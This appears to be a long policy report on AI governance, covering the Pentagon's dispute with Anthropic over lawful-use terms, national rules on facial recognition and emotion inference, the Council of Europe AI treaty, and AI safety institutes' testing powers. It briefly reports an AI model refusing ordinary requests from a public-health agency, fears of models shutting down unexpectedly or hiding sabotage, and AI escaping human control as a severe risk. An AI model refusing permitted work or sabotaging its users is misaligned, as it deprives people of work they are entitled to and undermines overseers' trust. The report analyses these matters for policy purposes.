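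**The reach of the law.** Much surveillance law dates from a time when analysing records took a lot of work. Suppose an agency lawfully holds travel, purchase and phone records on a million people. If an analyst needs two hours to turn one person's records into a profile of their habits, friends and politics, a million profiles take two million hours, or about 1,000 analysts working for a year. If a model can write each profile for ten cents, all of them cost $100,000. The agency's right to hold the records has not changed, but the labour needed to profile people no longer protects most of them.

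The usual reply is that legislators should close such gaps, since a contract covers only one supplier's model. Anthropic's exclusion also protected only Americans' privacy. Both points are good reasons to want a law, but weaker reasons to give up the contractual limit in the meantime, because a new law may take years and many statutes exempt national security anyway.

When the Defense Department buys AI for autonomous weapons, it is a customer that writes some of the rules itself. The main American policy on human control of such weapons has long been a department directive, which the department can revise without a vote in Congress. If "lawful" depends on a rule like this, the department can expand the uses a contract allows after signing it. A supplier could ask that the contract keep the rules in force at signing, but the department would then be accepting limits that the law might no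 longer impose, which is what it was trying to avoid.

A model may also be too unreliable for a lawful use. At a hearing in July, government lawyers said the department feared hidden sabotage because AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that it cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. If the department cannot rule out sabotage by testing, it also has less reason to trust a model with a decision to kill. In May, Katsas said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons out of much the same worry.

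The department can answer that commanders often use imperfect equipment because the alternative is worse, and that they are responsible for the result. This is a good answer when the risk falls mainly on soldiers who know about it, but less convincing when it falls on civilians whom the weapon might mistake for soldiers.

**Secret uses.** In a classified programme, "lawful" means in practice what the government's own lawyers believe the law allows. For years, the National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, with the approval of a secret court. Edward Snowden disclosed this to the public in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the law had never authorised the collection. Until that ruling, a supplier that had agreed to every lawful use would have had no contractual ground to object.

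Secrecy is a problem for the supplier too, because Anthropic could not see the department's requests and would probably not have known if someone had broken the rules. Congressional committees and inspectors with security clearances are better placed to find out. Still, an official asked to run a forbidden programme could cite a written exclusion, and the exclusion would barely restrict the department if, as it says, it has no such plans.

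Whether a supplier has a veto depends on when and how it can refuse a use. If the contract excludes a use, commanders know before planning an operation that they need another tool. Having to ask the supplier's permission during an operation would be much closer to a veto. Michael claimed that Anthropic proposed this in December 2025, when it said the department could call in real time to request an exception to one of its exclusions. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but commanders would not want an operation to depend on reaching the supplier by phone.

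A third possibility is that the model itself refuses. Katsas raised the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public-health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Unexpected refusals are dangerous in combat, but a lawful-use clause doesn't prevent them, because it doesn't change how the model was trained. The department needs to test every supplier's model for refusals before relying on it, even if the supplier accepts the clause.

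The veto argument also depends on how hard the supplier is to replace. Hegseth told Amodei in February that the department had many other vendors to choose from. If so, Anthropic could deny it only one product. The department can reply that replacing a model already in its systems takes months, during which it still depends on the old supplier. That is a reason to keep a second supplier ready and to settle disputed terms before installing a model. The argument for compulsion would be stronger if every capable developer refused the same essential work, but Congress should then decide whether to compel them.

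Together, the premises support a narrower conclusion than the one the department drew. A government may refuse to buy a model that comes with limits it dislikes, and it should never need a supplier's permission in the middle of an operation. But a use can be lawful simply because legislators have not yet considered it, so being lawful is not enough to make it acceptable. A company also does nothing wrong by declining to take part.

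### How purchasing rules spread

A large buyer's terms affect companies that never deal with it directly. After the February announcements, one of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with weapons. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company told the district court that the full measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

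The D.C. Circuit's ruling may prolong this effect. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggest in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor may find stopping simpler than proving that no part of its government work involves Claude. Smaller developers may also drop their limits on use before anyone asks them to, since few could survive losses on that scale.

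A government could use the same influence to add limits. It could refuse to buy any model for police work unless a person reviews each match, and suppliers might then build that review into the product they sell to everyone. The experts at the Athens Roundtable proposed writing red lines into purchasing rules to have this kind of effect. Such rules need no treaty and can be adopted quickly, but they can be repealed just as quickly, and they bind mainly companies that want to sell to the government.

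### What other governments should expect

Many governments buy American models, but few have the Pentagon's bargaining power. A small country's health ministry will usually get the developer's standard terms. Its defence ministry might ask for a clause allowing every lawful use, and the developer would then have to consider whose law applies. Some countries permit the surveillance of journalists or opposition parties. If lawfulness were enough to make a use acceptable, the developer would have no principled reason to refuse such a government.

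Supporters of the clause could limit it to democracies with independent courts, but someone would have to decide which countries qualify and notice when one no longer does. If the developer decides, a private company is again judging what governments may do. If the US government decides, for instance through export controls, other countries' access depends on American foreign policy.

Foreign buyers also have to consider how quickly their supplier's situation can change. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept new terms. A ministry that depends on an American model could find its supplier under similar pressure to change its rules, or find that it has lost a large part of its business. One expensive response is for every region to build its own AI industry, as President Macron has urged.

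A cheaper precaution is to negotiate an installation like the one the Pentagon had. Anthropic could not alter or shut down the copies of Claude on the department's systems, and the department decided when to install a new version. A foreign government with the same arrangement could keep using a model during a dispute with its developer, at least until it needed a newer one. It could also write its own limits into the contract, such as a ban on mass surveillance of its residents, instead of relying on an American company's ban that protects only Americans.

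## Why national laws draw the limits differently

The limits a government writes into a contract bind one supplier, while a statute binds everyone in the territory. But legislatures have written very different statutes on, for example, live facial recognition by police and software that infers employees' emotions. Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a list of people the police are looking for. Software that infers emotions might, for instance, analyse the voices of call-centre staff for signs of anger.

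| Place | Live facial recognition by police | Software that infers employees' emotions |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Forbidden, with narrow exceptions that each member state may adopt (AI Act, Article 5(1)(h)) | Forbidden if it relies on biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons (AI Act, Article 5(1)(f)) |
| Texas | Allowed, unless it infringes a person's rights or breaks another law (Business and Commerce Code, section 552.054) | Allowed, but capturing face geometry or a voiceprint for a commercial purpose requires notice and consent (section 503.001) |
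| China | Allowed on conditions: necessary for public security, with visible signs (Personal Information Protection Law, Article 26) | Allowed on conditions: a specific purpose and sufficient necessity for using biometric data (same law, Article 28) |
| South Korea | Allowed on conditions: a legal basis for biometric data (Personal Information Protection Act, Article 23) and duties on the system's provider (AI Basic Act, Article 34) | Allowed on conditions: data protection law applies, with extra duties on the provider if the system affects decisions such as hiring (AI Basic Act, Article 34) |

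### Europe's bans and their exceptions

Article 5 of the EU AI Act originally banned eight practices, and those bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Each ban has several conditions, and a system breaks the law only if it meets all of them, as the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, explains in *Prohibited practices*.

The ban on live facial recognition applies to police in publicly accessible places. RGPD's *Prohibited AI practices*, which reproduces the original article, sets out three exceptions. Police may use the technology to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to try to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life, and to look for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

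None of these exceptions applies automatically. Suppose the police want to search a railway station for an abducted child:

1. Their country must already have a law that allows live facial recognition for this purpose.
2. The police must assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database.
3. A court or an independent authority must approve the search and limit its duration, its area and the people it covers.
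4. The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for.
5. They must notify the national data protection authority and the authority that supervises AI products.

In an emergency, the police may start a search without approval if they ask for it within 24 hours. If the court refuses, they must stop and delete everything they collected. A member state may also adopt only some of the exceptions, or none, so the same search could be legal in one EU country and illegal in another. The Bundesnetzagentur gives police cameras that scan a shopping mall for wanted people as an example of a forbidden use.

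This ban covers only the use of live facial recognition, so a European company may still build and sell such a system. The police may also search recordings afterwards, which the act regulates as high-risk but does not forbid.

The ban on inferring emotions covers sellers as well as users, but only at work and in education. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur mentions call centres that use webcams and voice recognition to track their employees' anger. It explains that such software is unreliable because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that employees and students are in a vulnerable position.

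The EU added two more bans in July 2026, one covering realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people who have not consented, and the other covering child sexual abuse material. They took effect on 2 December, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Prohibited AI Practices*.

The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), treats developers and deployers differently. A developer may not sell a system whose purpose is to generate such material. It also may not sell one that foreseeably and reproducibly does so without major technical changes, unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the rule only if it uses a system for the purpose of making such material.

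Developers can still build the underlying capability under the ban, which works more like a risk threshold. The regulation allows an image generator that could produce such pictures to stay on the market if its safeguards match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Regulators will have to decide case by case what reduction is sufficient.

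The amendment does not cover cartoonish pictures or medical images made with the patient's consent. It also allows investigators and testers to generate abuse material to solve crimes or check whether a system complies, if national law provides a defence.

EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that EU legislators rushed the two bans and bypassed the act's procedure for reviewing its list of bans. That procedure might have produced clearer wording, but victims would have waited longer for protection.

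### The Texas test of intent

Texas restricts some of the same uses, but its limits often depend on what the developer intended. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, in force since January 2026, places most of its duties on government agencies. Each of its bans on private companies requires intent, according to *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

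One section of the Texas law forbids developing or deploying an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, violence or crime (the quoted wording is from an earlier version). If a company trained a companion chatbot to keep users talking and it ended up encouraging a teenager to hurt himself, Texas would have to show that the company intended the chatbot to encourage self-harm before punishing it under this section. The EU's ban on manipulation covers techniques with the "objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour. A European regulator would still have to show that the chatbot used subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, but not that the company wanted anyone to come to harm.

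The difference is greater for sexual deepfakes. Texas forbids developing or deploying AI systems with the "sole intent" of producing them, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. A photo editor that makes ordinary corrections but can also make anyone in a picture appear nude has more than one purpose, so its maker could probably avoid this ban. In the EU, the same company would break the law unless it had adequate safeguards against the creation of such nude images.

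The main argument for an intent test is that it protects developers who did not intend harm. They can't foresee everything customers will do with a general-purpose model, and a small firm may not be able to afford the safeguards a regulator later considers adequate. But the test also protects a developer who receives a hundred complaints and ignores them. Prosecutors can try to infer intent from advertising or internal messages, though careful companies will leave little evidence in either.

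The developer's intent matters less for police. Section 552.054, which the Texas Legislature (2025) added to the state's business code, stops government bodies from using AI to identify a specific person from biometric data without consent, but only if gathering the data would infringe a constitutional or other legal right. The Security Industry Association, an industry group, notes in *Groundbreaking Texas AI Law Also Brings Needed Clarity* (2025) that the law does not otherwise restrict the government's use of biometrics. Live facial recognition is therefore legal in Texas until someone shows that it violates a right, and American courts have not settled whether scanning faces on a public street does. European police need permission before they start, whereas in Texas a person whose face the police have scanned has to challenge them afterwards, and may never learn about the scan.

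The Texas act does not ban software that infers employees' emotions. A 2009 state law does require companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing face geometry or a voiceprint for a commercial purpose. That law may cover some of this software, but an employee who needs the job can hardly refuse consent.

### China's content rules and South Korea's list of duties

China's interim measures on generative AI prohibit services for the public from generating content that incites the overthrow of the state, harms national unity or spreads obscenity, among other things. Providers must demonstrate that their models will not produce forbidden content on sensitive topics, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*. Under such a rule, nobody has to show what the user intended or that another person was harmed. China also has a non-binding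 national framework that recommends avoiding or strictly controlling high-risk applications.

China has separate rules for facial recognition, the *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), which took effect that June. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued them with the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. Anyone who installs the equipment in a public place must need it for public security and put up clear signs. This can stop a shop from identifying its customers for marketing. It restricts the police much less, since public security is their job, and the rules do not require a judge's approval.

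China's facial recognition measures cover only uses that identify people, and they exempt research and the training of algorithms, according to the law firm Hunton's *China Releases New Rules Regarding the Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. They would not cover software that judges an employee's mood without identifying the employee. China's general privacy law still applies to biometric data, but its requirement of a specific purpose and sufficient necessity restricts employers much less than the European ban does.

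South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, contains no list of forbidden uses. It defines a category of "high-impact" AI, which includes analysing biometric data for criminal investigations and making assessments that seriously affect people, such as hiring assessments. Companies that provide these systems must manage the risks, arrange human oversight and keep records. The Act therefore imposes duties on some uses that the EU forbids. Korea's criminal and privacy laws still forbid particular acts, whether or not someone uses AI to commit them.

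Brazil may eventually follow the European approach more closely. Its AI bill would ban exploitative uses, social scoring and autonomous weapons, but it was still pending when *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* described it.

### Where the differences come from

Some of these differences reflect values, so no technical committee can settle them. China's ban on content that undermines the state would violate the American constitution, which protects criticism of the government. The EU accepts that its new bans restrict free expression and business, but considers them proportionate because they cover only realistic depictions of identifiable people or child abuse material. The main disagreement over facial recognition is how far to trust the police.

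Legislatures that share a value may still choose different legal techniques. The EU and Texas both want to stop sexual deepfakes, but the EU regulates foreseeable results and Texas regulates intentions. The choice of technique also determines who bears the burden of carelessness. Victims bear more of it under the Texas rule, while the European rule makes developers pay for safeguards.

Other differences come from how each law defines its terms and whom it covers. Under the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work, "emotion" includes anger but not physical states such as fatigue, so an employer may use a camera to check whether a lorry driver is falling asleep. The ban covers only systems that use biometric data, such as a voice or a facial expression. It therefore does not cover software that looks for resentment in the wording of employees' emails, although an employee might find this just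 as intrusive. The EU's ban on social scoring applies to companies and public bodies, whereas the Texas ban applies only to government.

The Texas act defines "governmental entity" to cover only state and local bodies, so federal agents could use live facial recognition in Houston without breaking it. The definition also excludes hospital districts and public universities, so the act's rule on biometric identification apparently would not apply to a university's campus police.

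Exemptions for defence and national security create the widest gaps. The EU AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that this exemption extends to the practices the act forbids. Suppose the police and an intelligence service watch the same square with cameras that run the same software. The police need a court's approval to search for a murderer, but the act does not restrict the intelligence service's search for a spy, though other laws may. If the police start using the intelligence service's system, the act applies to it. South Korea has a similar exemption.

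Governments defend these exemptions by arguing that they cannot register secret operations in a database or explain them to a product regulator. EU countries have also kept most authority over national security for themselves. These are good reasons to have a separate supervisor with security clearance, but they do not show that the limits should be removed, since a ban on social scoring, for example, would not reveal any secrets. And because the government usually decides what counts as national security, it can exempt some of its most intrusive systems from the law.

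### When one service crosses borders

Many AI laws apply to foreign companies. In Texas, a developer is anyone whose system is "offered, sold, leased, given, or otherwise provided" in the state, wherever they are based. The EU AI Act covers foreign companies that sell in the EU, and foreign providers and deployers whose systems' output is used there. South Korea's act covers conduct abroad that affects the country's market or users.

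Suppose a call centre in Manila answers calls for a German insurer, using Texan software that rates the staff's mood from their voices. If managers in Germany use the ratings to decide which staff to keep on the contract, the software's output is used in the EU, and the European ban may apply. If only the supervisor in Manila sees the ratings, the ban probably doesn't apply. The employees' experience is the same in both cases, and they may not know who sees the ratings.

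Several authorities can also investigate the same problem at once. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the European Commission, two British regulators and the Irish data protection authority each opened formal investigations in connection with AI-generated sexualised images. Companies dislike answering similar questions several times, but overlapping investigations make it harder for one slow or friendly regulator to protect a company everywhere.

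A company can deal with conflicting laws through regional blocking, which means refusing service to people whose internet address, phone number or payment card belongs to a certain country. In 2023, OpenAI switched off ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after the country's privacy regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Governments can also impose blocking. China's interim measures allow the authorities to order the blocking of foreign AI services that break its rules.

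People can get around blocks by routing their connection through another country. For open-weight models, a block is mostly a contract term. Meta's terms for Llama 4 don't give people and companies based in the EU the right to use its image-processing models, but nothing in a downloaded file checks where the computer is. Blocking also punishes the wrong people when a company leaves a country over one disputed feature, because residents lose all the other features too.

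A company can instead apply the strictest rule everywhere, as Meta did when it copied six European prohibitions into its worldwide policy. This works best for a general-purpose product, where the forbidden use brings in little money and separate versions would be expensive. It works badly for specialised products. A firm that sells only software for monitoring employees' emotions would have nothing left to sell if it applied the European ban worldwide, so it will give up only its European customers.

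Following the strictest law is also undesirable when that law is repressive. If a developer applied China's content rules everywhere, people in Brazil or Norway could not use its model to write political satire. Sometimes no single rule can comply with every country's law, because one country requires what another forbids. A company that reported its European users to the Chinese authorities for content forbidden in China could break European privacy law.

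### Countries that take rules made elsewhere

Most countries have no developer of leading models, and the rules that affect them come largely from the United States, Europe and China. A bank in Nairobi might build a customer service chatbot on an American model and accept terms written in San Francisco. Switching to a Chinese open-weight model would free it from those terms, but that model may be trained to avoid subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive. Kenya's parliament has no vote on the American company's terms or the Chinese model's training.

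A country's ban on an AI product does not necessarily protect people in other countries. EDRi criticises the continued export of AI systems that are forbidden inside the EU. A European company can't sell emotion-monitoring software for use in a Paris office, but Article 5 does not stop it from selling the same software to an employer in Lagos. The EU could close this gap by banning such exports. Some importing governments might object that the EU was making their decisions for them, but that objection would be hard to make about a product that the EU considers incompatible with human dignity and still allows companies to sell abroad.

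Rules written elsewhere can also overlook local problems. *Harnessing the Power of AI* (2026) reports on expert discussions held in 2025 by Globethics, an ethics organisation based in Geneva. One example was a model that treats Arabic dialects as mistakes and converts them into standard Arabic. Lists of catastrophic risks would not include this, but it matters to people whose dialect disappears from official letters and schoolbooks. Participants also thought many governments were unprepared to address what their societies need from AI.

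These countries do have some power, mainly over access to their markets. A former minister at the Globethics discussions asked why only Brazil had taken down a chatbot that sexually manipulated children. This is one participant's account, but it illustrates how a country without a leading developer can act against a foreign product. Brazil has more than 200 million people, which gives companies a reason to fix a problem and return. A company might leave a small country instead, so small countries have more influence if they adopt common rules with their neighbours.

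Countries without leading AI developers need people who can test AI products, as well as rules. Schwab and colleagues counted 127 prohibitions in such places, which suggests that writing rules is not the main obstacle. A ministry that cannot check whether a model follows its rules in Swahili or Bengali depends on tests that foreign developers and governments have probably run mostly in English.

### The Council of Europe convention

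The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has tried to bridge such differences with a treaty. On 17 May 2024, it adopted the first legally binding international agreement on AI (CAIDP, *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence*, 2024). The treaty covers AI systems from design to decommissioning, and countries outside Europe may join.

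The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, three of them from members of the Council of Europe, according to Irish Tech News. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) records Bosnia and Herzegovina's ratification on 28 October, and the Council of Europe had listed no others by 9 November. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so only Bosnia's ratification counts towards the three. Three more signatories must ratify, at least two of them members. The treaty then provides for a wait of at least three months before it enters into force.

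The Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl lists 21 signatories to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. They include the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel, but not China. No African country has signed, and Uruguay is the only signatory from Latin America. Among countries without leading AI developers, European ones such as Moldova and Iceland are well represented, but others barely are. African governments could still join, but they had no part in negotiating the text.

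The convention would not settle either case. It requires each party only to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, although *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* describes the convention as including a moratorium on such AI. A country could examine live facial recognition by police, decide that its safeguards are good enough and continue using it. It would still have to give people whose rights the system violated a way to complain, which some countries do not offer now.

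Each party to the convention can either apply its principles directly to private companies, such as an employer that monitors workers' emotions, or take other appropriate measures. Norway declared that it would apply the principles, and the EU will do so through the AI Act, which already contains its ban on such monitoring. Ukraine chose other measures. All three can comply with the convention while treating the same software differently.

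The treaty also has the usual security exemptions. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defence. The negotiators probably could not have won American or British signatures without these exemptions, but they leave out some of the most powerful users of AI.

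### Three remedies

One remedy is for countries to agree on a short list of forbidden uses. Child sexual abuse material is the best candidate, since the EU and Texas both ban AI systems for making it and many other countries punish people who produce it. Social scoring and mass surveillance are much less promising, even though UNESCO's members, including China, adopted a 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI that calls for prohibiting both. China still lets its police use facial recognition without a court's approval, and it can argue that its cameras serve public security and are therefore not mass surveillance.

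A list would therefore need shared definitions and worked examples as well as shared headings. For abuse material, states would have to decide whether a developer is responsible for foreseeable results or only for intended ones, and whether testers may generate the material to check a system. They could agree on a minimum, such as a ban on systems built to produce abuse material, and leave the EU free to demand more. Such a ban would not cover systems that can produce the material because their developers were careless.

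Mutual recognition would let each country keep its own rules. A company that passed an approved test in Seoul could sell in Toronto without repeating it. Countries already do this for many ordinary products, and it would save small countries the cost of testing everything themselves. But it works only where countries want the same result and differ in how they check for it. South Korea and Canada could accept each other's tests of whether a hiring system makes too many mistakes. The EU could not accept a certificate from Texas for software that infers employees' emotions, because the EU objects to the use even when the software works.

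Recognition of another country's tests also has to remain workable despite the security exemptions. The EU twice approved arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, and its highest court struck both down, in 2015 and 2020, largely because American intelligence agencies had too much access to the data. Companies that had relied on the arrangements had to find another legal basis for their transfers. A country would also need to notice if a partner weakened its testing, because otherwise companies would take their products to the least demanding laboratory.

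The remaining option is **agreement on severe risks only**, such as AI that helps people build biological weapons or escapes human control. Governments that disagree about free speech and policing still want to avoid a pandemic, and the harm would cross borders regardless of their laws. This is the most realistic basis for including both the United States and China. Its weakness is that the military exemptions would leave many of these risks outside the agreement. A state might forbid companies to build dangerous cyber capabilities while continuing to develop them itself.

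People also disagree about which risks are "severe". The Globethics participants did not agree on a single most critical risk, and one of them called ranking the risks "almost impossible". Their main strategies included "addressing existing harms", but a treaty about catastrophes would leave police surveillance, emotion monitoring and the loss of dialects to national law. Governments of countries without leading AI developers could reasonably ask for something in return for their support, for example access to test results, prompt incident reports, and help with testing models in their own languages.

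## What AI safety institutes are and what powers they have

A government that wants help testing AI models would mostly have to ask an AI safety institute. Britain set up the first one in November 2023, and the US Commerce Department created another the same month. Other countries followed, but their institutes differ in what they study and how much they can demand of companies.

Britain's founding policy paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave the institute three functions, which most later institutes share:

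- It tests advanced models to find out what they can do and how well their safeguards work.
- It does research on better tests and on ways to make AI systems safer.
- It exchanges information with companies, other governments, researchers and the public, on a voluntary basis.

The third function gets test results to the people who make rules. In September 2026, for example, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament what the institute had found about how quickly models' cyber abilities were growing (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026).

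A regulator can investigate a company without its consent and punish it. According to the British policy paper, the institute "is not a regulator". The institute does not certify any system as safe and is not responsible for decisions to release a model. A standards body writes technical requirements that companies can adopt and laws can refer to, usually after long negotiations among many organisations. An institute may supply the test methods for such a standard. The American institute is less distinct from a standards body, because it belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and writes its own guidance.

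Private evaluators, such as the American non-profit METR, run similar tests and may have equally good scientists. But testers can only judge whether a model's advice would help someone build a weapon if they know what works, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also argued that government testers are free of commercial pressure, and that outsiders could not verify the results of companies' own tests. But an institute is not fully independent if it needs the company's permission to test, because a developer that dislikes one set of results can refuse to let it test the next model.

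### The institutes in late 2026

The table compares nine bodies. The American one, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

| Body | Home and legal basis | Access to models | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | A research organisation inside the science ministry, with no statute of its own | Agreements with developers | Nothing |
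| US CAISSI | Part of NIST in the Commerce Department, with no statute of its own | Agreements with developers | Nothing |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission, with powers under the AI Act | Can demand documents and access | Changes to a model, or its withdrawal from the market |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Inside a government information technology agency | Cooperation with companies | Nothing |
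| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | A research centre at Nanyang Technological University | Cooperation, and publicly available models | Nothing |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | Inside a state-funded research institute; the AI Basic Act provides for it | Cooperation with companies | Nothing, though the science ministry can investigate companies |
| Canada's AI Safety Institute | Part of the industry ministry, with research at other public bodies | Cooperation with companies | Nothing |
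| IndiaAI Safety Institute | A network of universities and other partners under a government programme | Cooperation with its partners | Nothing |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | An alliance of universities and research bodies, several of them state-backed | Cooperation; some members build models themselves | Nothing, though the internet regulator can demand safety assessments |

South Korea and China have compulsory AI rules, but their institutes do not enforce them. The Chinese association mainly represents the country's researchers in discussions abroad. A company that wants to launch a public chatbot in China has to satisfy the Cyberspace Administration, not the association.

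Budgets vary widely. The US institute, CAISSI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. That puts the British budget at around $80 million. The US budget is surprisingly small for the country with the most leading developers. Canada set aside 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them draft policy or promote the use of AI and do not test models.

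### Access by agreement

The American centre gets access to models through written agreements. It signed the first two with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes joint research and pre-release tests. NIST renegotiated the 2024 agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that both remain in force.

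Developers may also hand over models with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Testers need these models to measure capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide.

Agreements are weak because a company can decline to sign them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the original agreements did not include every leading developer or require anyone to tell the public about the tests. Meta is not among the five companies that have signed.

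Britain's institute also depends on consent, and most of the models it wants to test are American. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says that in October 2026 the institute was evaluating the newest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government", which suggests that Washington had some part in arranging the tests. In the same announcement, Narayan told developers that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". This was a request, because the institute has no power to stop a release.

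The United States added a second voluntary scheme on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out how it works:

1. National security and other agencies develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and a threshold for concern.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, decides which models cross the threshold.
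3. The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to receive the model early.

The order gives NIST, the parent of the American institute, only a consultative role. It also provides that this scheme does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release.

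In August, the White House finalised the tests, which measure hacking abilities, but an official gave no details about the metrics or how the government would report the results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

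The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models by it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* adds that secrecy undermines public trust, in America and abroad. The government has good reason to hide the test questions, because a developer could train its model on them and an attacker could learn from them. That reason applies much less to the scheme's rules, such as who qualifies as a trusted partner.

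The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme could also miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. It mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. So the American government can compel a developer in some circumstances, but not through the institute or this voluntary scheme.

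### What the EU AI Office can demand

The European Commission created the AI Office in January 2024, and the AI Act then gave it a part in enforcing the law. The Commission is the regulator for general-purpose models and acts through the office. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to use the following powers:

1. It can require a developer to hand over documents, including the results of safety tests.
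2. If the documents do not settle whether the developer complies, or if there may be a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access through the developer's software interface or to the source code.
3. The Commission can require the developer to obey the act or reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also restrict the sale of the model, or have the developer withdraw or recall it.
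4. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU can fine a company just for refusing an evaluation. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. It can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. A company that refuses an evaluation by the British institute breaks no law.

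Even with these powers, the European office is not always better informed than the British and American institutes. The act does not require developers of general-purpose models to get approval before release, while those institutes may test a model weeks before release if the developer agrees. Companies may also speak more openly to scientists who cannot fine them. But a voluntary arrangement reveals least about the companies with the most to hide, so Europe's right to insist on cooperation matters most with them.

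### Whether safety includes bias and democracy

In 2023, Britain asked its institute to study how AI could help with cyberattacks and weapons, how well safeguards worked, and whether people might lose control of AI systems. The institute's remit also covered "societal impacts", which included psychological harm, invasions of privacy, manipulation, biased answers, discrimination and damage to democracy.

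The government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers wanted it to concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. They said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on criminal uses of AI.

Four months later, the US Commerce Department made its own change, with a sharper political tone. It dropped "safety" from its institute's name and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The institute's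 guidance was voluntary, so it had never had the power to limit anyone.

By March 2026 the centre had five areas of focus, which its chief of staff presented in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026): spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The list does not include discrimination, privacy or manipulation. The Congressional Research Service describes a wider shift in American policy from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks.

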